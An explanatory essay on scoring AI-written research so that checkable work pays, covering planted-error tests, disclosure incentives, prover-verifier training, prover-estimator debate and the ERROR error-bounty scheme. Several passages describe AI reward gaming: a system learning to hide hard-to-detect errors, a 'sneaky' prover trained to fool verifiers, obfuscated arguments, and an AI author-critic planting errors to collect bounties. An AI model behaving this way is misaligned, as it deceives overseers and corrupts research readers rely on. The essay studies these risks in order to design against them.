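The tests also included copies without planted errors, on which less than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Language models made most of these judgments, and a person checked the scoring of detections for only one paper. A developer who penalised work for every flag about mathematics would punish a lot of correct work.

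### Why planted errors may be easier to find

Planted errors often contradict the text around them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used find-and-replace edits, such as changing a number in the abstract so that it no longer matched the results. The researchers also reviewed the errors to make sure reviewers could detect them. Double-counting patients creates no such contradiction, because the abstract, tables and conclusion all report the same wrong figure.

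The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can depend on which errors are chosen. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, so he replaced them with subtler ones, many of them deletions. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that the best AI reviewer caught only 27% of the errors in a test on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. That test also used different reviewers from Litvak's, so the choice of errors may not explain the whole gap. *FLAWS* (2025) aims its errors at each paper's main claims, on the grounds that standard types of error may have little to do with a paper's argument.

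Nobody knows what mix of errors real papers contain. Litvak considers estimating it from detection rates. If checkers catch 10% of one type of error, the scorer would assume that papers contain ten times as many as the checkers found. He rejects this for now because when no system catches a type of error, the scorer can't tell whether it is common or absent.

Some biases instead make checkers look worse than they are. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that, of 40 of its own planted errors examined by hand, only 33 were judged valid. Five were ambiguous and two were not errors at all, so a checker that rightly ignored those two would be counted as having missed them.

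Training is probably the most serious source of overestimates. Like the model that Wen and colleagues trained, a system rewarded for surviving scrutiny could stop making easily detected errors but keep making the others. Planted errors of the old kind would still be easy to find, so the estimate of *d* would stay high while its true value fell.

A developer can make planted errors more realistic by introducing them before the system writes the paper. For the arthritis study, the developer could duplicate some patients in a copy of the records, then have the system repeat its analysis and write the paper using that copy. The error would then affect the whole paper consistently, as a natural one would.

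### When the scorer overestimates detection

Suppose checkers find 90% of wrong numbers but only 10% of omissions. The scorer plants seven wrong numbers for every omission and estimates *d* at 0.8. After training, the system's own errors include seven omissions for every wrong number, so the true *d* is 0.2.

With *e*₀ at 0.3, the scorer gives a reward of 0.92 for each unflagged claim. If the system's error rate is also 0.3, the probability that such a claim is correct is only 0.74. The system's expected reward is 0.87 per claim, compared with 0.70 if the scorer had used the true *d*. Even a system that was wrong every time would have an expected reward of 0.74 per claim, more than it would get for claims that the scorer identified as uncheckable.

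The payout depends on the estimated *d*, but survival depends on the true *d*. A system that can lower the true *d* without changing the estimate therefore gains by hiding errors, as it did under the uncorrected reward. Scaled penalties have the same weakness. For example, if the scorer deducted 1.25 per flag when the correct deduction was 5, a system with an error rate of 0.3 would score 0.925 on average instead of 0.70.

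Deliberately underestimating *d* isn't a safe solution. If the true *d* is 0.8 and the scorer assumes 0.2, openness benefits only systems with error rates below 7.5%. Systems with higher error rates, even those wrong only 10% of the time, would do better to produce work that the scorer considers uncheckable.

The scorer may be able to tell from the number of flags that something is wrong, but not what caused it. With *e*₀ at 0.3 and *d* at 0.8, the scorer expects checkers to flag 24% of claims. If they flag only 6%, the system's error rate may have fallen to 7.5%, or the true *d* to 0.2. A full-access audit of 100 unflagged claims would find about two errors in the first case and about 26 in the second.

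## Do disclosure rules and paid critics make checkable work pay?

A scorer who can't measure the detection probability *d* can instead leave it to authors to show that others can check their claims. Economists have studied this idea in markets where the seller knows more than the buyer. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has a low lifetime cost. A wary customer will wonder what the salesman has left out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that if customers are wary enough, sellers end up revealing everything. The argument assumes that a seller can withhold information but can't lie, because customers can verify whatever he shows them.

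### Why silence can become a bad sign

Suppose papers come in four equally common quality levels, at which the chance that the main result is correct is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. Each author knows their own paper's level. Releasing the data reveals the level to the scorer, who gives the paper a score equal to it. The scorer can't tell the other papers apart, so each of them gets the average level of the papers whose authors withhold data. (The figures here and in later examples without a source are invented.)

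| Levels at which authors withhold data | Score without data | Levels at which authors would gain by releasing data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | None |

The best authors gain the most from releasing their data, so they release it first. This lowers the average level of the authors who still withhold theirs, which gives the next-best authors a reason to release. In the end only the worst authors withhold data, and the scorer can infer their level from that. A scorer can reach the same result in one step by announcing that every paper without data will score 0.3. A survival reward instead encourages authors to withhold data, since a paper that nobody can check scores 1.

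### What breaks the argument

Releasing data takes work, and it may help a rival publish first. If these drawbacks reduce an author's reward for releasing by the equivalent of 0.15, the process in the table stops at the third row, because an author at 0.5 would be left with only 0.35. If the reduction is 0.25, it stops at the second row, and at 0.35 nobody releases anything. The papers without released data then include both bad ones and decent ones whose authors couldn't justify the effort.

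Privacy rules have a similar effect. Suppose the law bars half the authors at each level from releasing their data. Authors at 0.9 and 0.7 who are free to release will still do so, but those at 0.5 and 0.3 will withhold their data because the scorer can't tell them from authors who have no choice. Papers without data then average 0.53, which is more than authors at 0.5 or 0.3 would get by releasing. The scorer could still announce a score of 0.3 for papers without data, but the barred authors would then get half of what their papers deserve on average.

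Authors may also not know how good their own work is. An AI system that hasn't noticed it counted patients twice can't withhold the records to hide the mistake. If no authors know how good their papers are, withholding data reveals nothing about quality, and papers score 0.6 on average with or without data. Everyone will then withhold data if releasing it is even slightly burdensome. Announcing a score of 0.3 for papers without data still works, because authors can expect to double their score by releasing it.

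The original argument also assumes that readers are suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of research seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what the missing data would have shown. A developer would therefore do better to build a penalty for silence into the reward than to rely on readers to impose one.

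### Scoring unverifiable claims as false

The strictest penalty gives an unverifiable claim the same score as a wrong one. A claim earns 1 if a checker confirms it, and 0 if the checker refutes it or can't settle it. If a share *v* of a system's claims is verifiable, its error rate is *e* for verifiable and unverifiable claims alike, and checkers make no mistakes, its average score is

*v*(1 − *e*)

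Any system that is sometimes right can raise this score by making more of its claims verifiable. A system that is wrong half the time earns 0.5 if all its claims are verifiable and 0 if none are. When the reward was the probability that an unflagged claim is correct, the same system did best by making its claims hard to verify. Verifiability also increases how much a system gains from being accurate, whereas under a survival reward, making claims harder to verify reduces that gain.

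Suppose checkers confirm six of a paper's ten claims, refute one and can't settle three. A survival reward that counts every unflagged claim gives the paper 0.9, while the strict rule, which counts only confirmed claims, gives it 0.6. The system then releases more records, and checkers confirm two of the unsettled claims and refute the third. The paper's survival score falls to 0.8, and its strict score rises to 0.8.

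The drift rate in the XCIENTIST audit similarly counts unsettled claims against a system, although a later review found support for most of those claims. A score of 0 is therefore a poor estimate of whether an unverifiable claim is true. It is meant to give the system a reason to supply evidence.

The rule only works if somebody attempts the check. If the scorer only looks for a data file and a code file, a system can pass by uploading both, whatever they contain. The files may be useless, as Yue and colleagues found with most of the papers whose code they tried to run. A better condition is that the scorer's own program can rerun the analysis from the released files and reproduce the paper's numbers. A rerun of the arthritis study would reproduce the double counting, but a checker with working files could then search them for duplicate patients.

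Vague claims are harder to handle because a checker would have to confirm that a drug "may influence blood pressure", and the claim would score 1. The scorer could require each claim to state what result would refute it, or add a separate reward for detail, like the one Chen and colleagues tested.

### Training a model to be easy to check

A reader may struggle to follow an argument even when the author releases everything. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker could follow. They used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

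A large model, the *prover*, writes worked solutions. A much smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Depending on its prompt, the prover tries to get a high score for either correct solutions (the helpful prover) or wrong ones (the misleading prover, which Kirchner and colleagues call "sneaky").

Training alternates between the two models over several rounds. In each round, the team first trains a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. It then trains a fresh copy of the prover in both roles against that verifier. Each new verifier therefore learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones. The two models train on separate sets of problems.

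In the version that worked best, the prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem and the verifier scores each one. A solution that scores below the batch average gets a reward of −1. A solution that scores above the average gains its margin over the average if it suits the prover's role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. For the helpful prover, a correct solution that scores 0.8 above the average earns 0.8, while a wrong solution with the same score earns −0.8. A correct solution that scores below the average still earns −1, so the helpful prover gains only from solutions that are both correct and convincing to the verifier.

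The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds of training. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with newly trained misleading provers. They rewarded one of these provers only for convincing the verifier, much like a survival reward with a very fast checker. A verifier whose initial training used a thousandth of the prover's computing power could still be fooled by that prover until the fourth round. When the verifier's initial training used a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the attacks succeeded after the first round.

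The team also asked human contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, even though only the small verifier had influenced that prover's training. They became less accurate at judging the misleading prover's solutions, whose errors grew subtler. The evidence for this drop in accuracy comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

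For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It solved more problems than the helpful prover, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than the untrained model's solutions. The helpful prover's final solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the prover trained only on answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax".

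This comparison points to a risk in full-access audits, since a system that auditors reward only for being right might produce correct papers that nobody else can check. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting a model reason freely and then having it write a separate proof for the checker, which might avoid much of the accuracy loss that comes from training a model to be checkable.

The method has limits that matter for research. Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers to train both models. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier of the same size didn't become more robust. The small verifier lacked ability, but it was given the whole problem and the whole solution. Training of this kind might make the methods section of the arthritis paper clearer, but it couldn't reveal duplicate patients in records that the verifier isn't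 given.

### When neither side can find the flaw

A developer can have a second model argue against the first instead of relying on a weaker checker alone. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one model makes a claim, another attacks it, and a person decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large piece of software. The critic objects to one function, then to one step in that function, and finally to the version of a library that the step uses, so the judge has to check only the library version.

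This works only if the critic can find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both sides that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither side can tell which without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The critic has to challenge a range and will probably pick the wrong one. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments by Barnes (2020).

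Readers of a long scientific paper can be in the critic's position. They may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show which of 40 steps fails. Unless someone demonstrates an error, the paper is not flagged and keeps its survival reward.

In prover-estimator debate, the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the critic, now called the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true. The prover then picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Apart from a scaling factor that grows in later rounds, the prover's reward for each bet is

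*a*(*z* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's probability. The prover sets *a* to 1 if *p* seems too low, −1 if it seems too high, and 0 if it seems about right. In the last round, *z* is the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the estimator gives a subclaim a probability of 0.9 and the prover bets that this is too high, the prover gains 0.9 if the judge finds the subclaim false and loses 0.1 if the judge finds it true. In earlier rounds, *z* comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover is betting that the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

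Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can give each "no factor here" claim a probability of 0.9 and also hold that the ten can't all be true. The prover doesn't know which range contains the factor, so it has no good bet. For a range without a factor, the estimator's probability is wrong by only 0.1, and if the prover splits that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The dishonest prover therefore earns almost nothing, even though nobody has found the flaw.

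### What prover-estimator debate proves and assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a positive reward against any estimator, however powerful. They also prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power and keeps the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers deserve.

An argument is suitable only if the prover can answer every subclaim that could come up, so a correct hunch isn't enough. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. It is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong.

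Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds do, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those findings to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. By the same definition, an argument that fails if any of its ten steps fails has a ρ of 10, because errors in different steps can add up.

An honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is here the number of levels at which the claim is split, not the detection probability. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. The estimator must be precise enough to detect rewards this small, which takes more computing power. The bound on its computing power also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

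If a correct claim has only unstable arguments, the estimator can defeat it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are that unstable. Like a rule that scores unverifiable claims as false, the protocol puts the burden of proof on the author, so it rejects some true claims.

The guarantees are theorems about idealised players. An early preprint defined stability in a way that made the proof of the main theorem fail, and the version of July 2026 corrects it. It is still an open question whether training would find the strategies in the proof. Experiments with ordinary debate have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues cite one in which debate didn't help people judging under time pressure, and another in which people judged better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Debate also can't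 replace missing evidence. An estimator can give a low probability to the claim that no patient appears twice, but somebody still has to check the records to settle it.

### Paying people to find errors

Human science has tried paying critics on a small scale. The psychologist Malte Elson, who leads the best-known scheme, argues that science can't rely on people finding errors by chance. His example in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* is an influential 2010 economics paper on government debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. A student who tried to reproduce it for a class assignment found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. Reinhart and Rogoff provided their data and admitted the errors, though they maintain their overall conclusion is sound. The problem took three years to find, so a reward for surviving two years of scrutiny would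 have been paid in full.

Elson's project, ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), copies the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to people who report security flaws. It has 250,000 Swiss francs in funding and runs from February 2024 to January 2028, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page. The team picks highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, and asks the authors to let it review them. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 francs per paper plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are, to a maximum of 2,500 francs. Authors get 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones.

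The first review covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel that partly summarised earlier studies. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, rechecked a tenth of those studies and found wrongly copied values, overlooked papers and a coding mistake in a figure, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. None of these changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study, and they found more mistakes and made some new ones. He later calculated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in his dataset, according to Nature. The journal's editor decided no correction was necessary, so a scoring program that searched only for corrections would have missed these errors.

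Elson reports in *The ERROR project* that by mid-2025 ERROR had published reviews of four papers, one of which had a major error that affected a core conclusion. With so few papers, the true share with major errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The project was also well behind its plan of about 100 reviews over four years, which at an even pace would have meant about 35 by then.

### Who agrees to be checked?

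By August 2024, ERROR had selected 134 papers but had received consent to review only 17 (13%). Few of the other authors replied. Some had lost the data, and some said that they couldn't legally share it. Elson acknowledges that many highly cited papers will go unexamined because the project needs their authors' consent.

Requiring authors' consent very probably skews the sample, though its effect on the error rate is uncertain. Authors who are confident in their work, or who keep their files in order, have more reason to agree, and they get a larger fee if the reviewer finds little. Wessel had been at college with Elson, and the two chose together which paper to submit. If four of the 17 papers had major errors, the share among all 134 could still be anything from 3% to 90%. ERROR can show which kinds of mistake reviewers find and what finding them costs, but it can't yet show how common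 mistakes are in psychology. An AI developer could avoid this problem by giving reviewers access to every paper its system writes, with no right of refusal.

### How payment changes what critics do

Paying critics for finding errors gives them a reason to look. In Kiri and colleagues' game, a researcher gave up 1 unit of payoff to check a paper and gained 4 for finding a flaw, so a quarter of papers were unsound. A bounty that raised the gain to 8 would halve that share. When checking took 3 units, nobody checked, but the same bounty would lead some researchers to check and reduce the unsound share from 50% to 37.5%.

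A bounty alone can't remove every unsound paper, because critics would stop checking once there was nothing left to find. A fixed fee that covers the cost of checking avoids this problem because critics receive it even when they find no errors, like the payment for confirming sound papers in the extended game. This makes ERROR's mix of a fee and a bonus sensible. However, in Lacetera and Zirulia's model, easier checking can also push authors towards topics that still go unchecked.

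Payment also attracts false reports of errors. Suppose an AI critic can write a report for 1 franc, each accepted report earns 500, and the judge mistakenly accepts 2% of invalid reports. An invalid report then earns 10 francs on average, so the critic profits by sending thousands. The scheme could charge for rejected reports. If an accepted report earns *b* and a rejected one loses *c*, a report is worth sending only when its chance of acceptance is above *c*/(*b* + *c*), ignoring the cost of writing it. In this example, a charge of 500 francs sets the threshold at 50%, and 1,500 sets it at 75%. But a high charge would also discourage critics from reporting real errors that they can't fully prove.

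Judges can be biased as well. *From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025), which examines software bug bounties, finds that well-regarded reporters get better outcomes than others for nearly identical reports. A scorer could hide the critic's identity from the judge.

Authors and critics could also collude. A reader commenting on *The ERROR project* asked whether someone could make mistakes on purpose and split the bounty with a friend. One of the project's leaders replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. With human authors the scheme seems far-fetched, because a paper has to become influential before anyone earns a bounty on it. It would be easier for an AI model rewarded as both author and critic, which would gain by planting errors whenever the critic's reward was larger than the author's loss. Setting the two equal, as in debate, removes that gain.

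The sums that ERROR pays authors are probably too small to change how they work. Asking authors for their data may matter more than paying them, since some of Bramley's trial teams reported their own errors after such a request. But a general invitation attracts few critics. Ruben Arslan, another of ERROR's leaders, had put an anonymous form for reporting mistakes on his website. *Bug Bounty Program* recounts that the form brought in a single report, which led to a published correction. Arslan now offers a bounty for errors in his own work.

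### Would research drift towards easy questions?

The main objection to rewarding checkability is that it draws work towards questions that are trivial or easy to measure. Suppose a system can either test a well-known drug in a slightly different age group or investigate why some patients stop responding to it. It is right 98% of the time on the first question, and a checker can settle every claim. It is right 60% of the time on the second, and a checker can settle 30% of its claims. If a claim scores 1 when a checker confirms it and 0 otherwise, the first question averages 0.98 per claim and the second averages 0.18.

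A survival reward also favours the easy question, but by much less. If checkers catch every error in the claims they can settle, the easy question scores 0.98 and the hard one 0.88. The objection is therefore correct, at least for a system that chooses its own topics. Giving no reward for claims that can't be checked reduces the incentive to hide errors but greatly increases the incentive to avoid difficult subjects.

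One reply is to score importance separately and multiply the two scores. In this example, the second question would have to count about 5.4 times as much as the first to earn the same. Adding the scores instead would let a system earn credit for a grand claim whether or not it was true. The scorer should also rate the question's importance before seeing any results, so that the system can't raise its rating by exaggerating them. ERROR similarly selects papers for their importance before anyone checks them.

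A scorer who rated importance by predicted citations, which Tong and colleagues used, would favour fashionable topics. Multiplying by importance also can't help a question that nobody can check, because its score stays at zero. A simpler remedy is for people to choose the questions and for the scorer to compare only papers on the same question. A paper on why patients stop responding would then compete only with other attempts to explain it. The reward would still affect which parts of the question the system answered, but the system could no longer switch to an easier topic.

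### Data that nobody can release

Many hospitals can't publish patient records. A rule that scored their studies as false would penalise some of the most useful medical research, and an AI system trained under that rule would turn to public datasets. The best solution is to let a trusted auditor see the data in private. The hospital keeps the records on its own computers, and the auditor runs the code there, searches for duplicate patients and releases only the verdict. Carlisle's checks at *Anaesthesia* show what one person with access can find. Elson also says technical solutions exist for authors who face legal barriers, although he doesn't push for them.

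Trusted access also lets the scorer treat silence as a sign of weak work again. In the example with four quality levels, weak authors could hide among those whom the law barred from releasing data. If every author can admit an auditor, the scorer no longer has to excuse those who neither do so nor release their data. Authors would still weigh the effort involved, and the scorer would have to pay the auditors. Private access is also a weaker safeguard than publication, because an auditor may miss a problem that one of many outside readers would have noticed.

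### Arguments without data

Conceptual work is harder to accommodate because it has no records for an auditor to inspect. If an AI system argued that a definition of fairness is incoherent, releasing more files wouldn't help anyone decide whether it was right. Prover-verifier training learns from known answers, which don't exist in such cases, and Kirchner and colleagues leave training without known answers for future work. Debate can at least break the argument into parts, but philosophical arguments often depend on every step, which makes them unstable, and people may disagree about even the simplest steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is right to distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments, though doing so would exclude some bad philosophy and probably some good philosophy as well.

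A developer who wants conceptual work could give unverifiable claims partial credit instead of zero. Let this credit be *s*, and let *c* be the cost of making a claim verifiable. A system with an error rate of *e* then gains by making its claims verifiable only if

*e* < 1 − *s* − *c*

When *c* is 0.1 and the credit is 0.3, every system with an error rate below 60% does better by being open. Raising the credit to 0.6 lowers that limit to 30%, so systems with error rates between 30% and 60% would then do better by staying unverifiable. The developer could reserve the higher credit for conceptual questions, but would have to decide which questions qualify before the system starts work. If the system could choose the label, it could get the higher credit by presenting a claim about patients as a conceptual argument.
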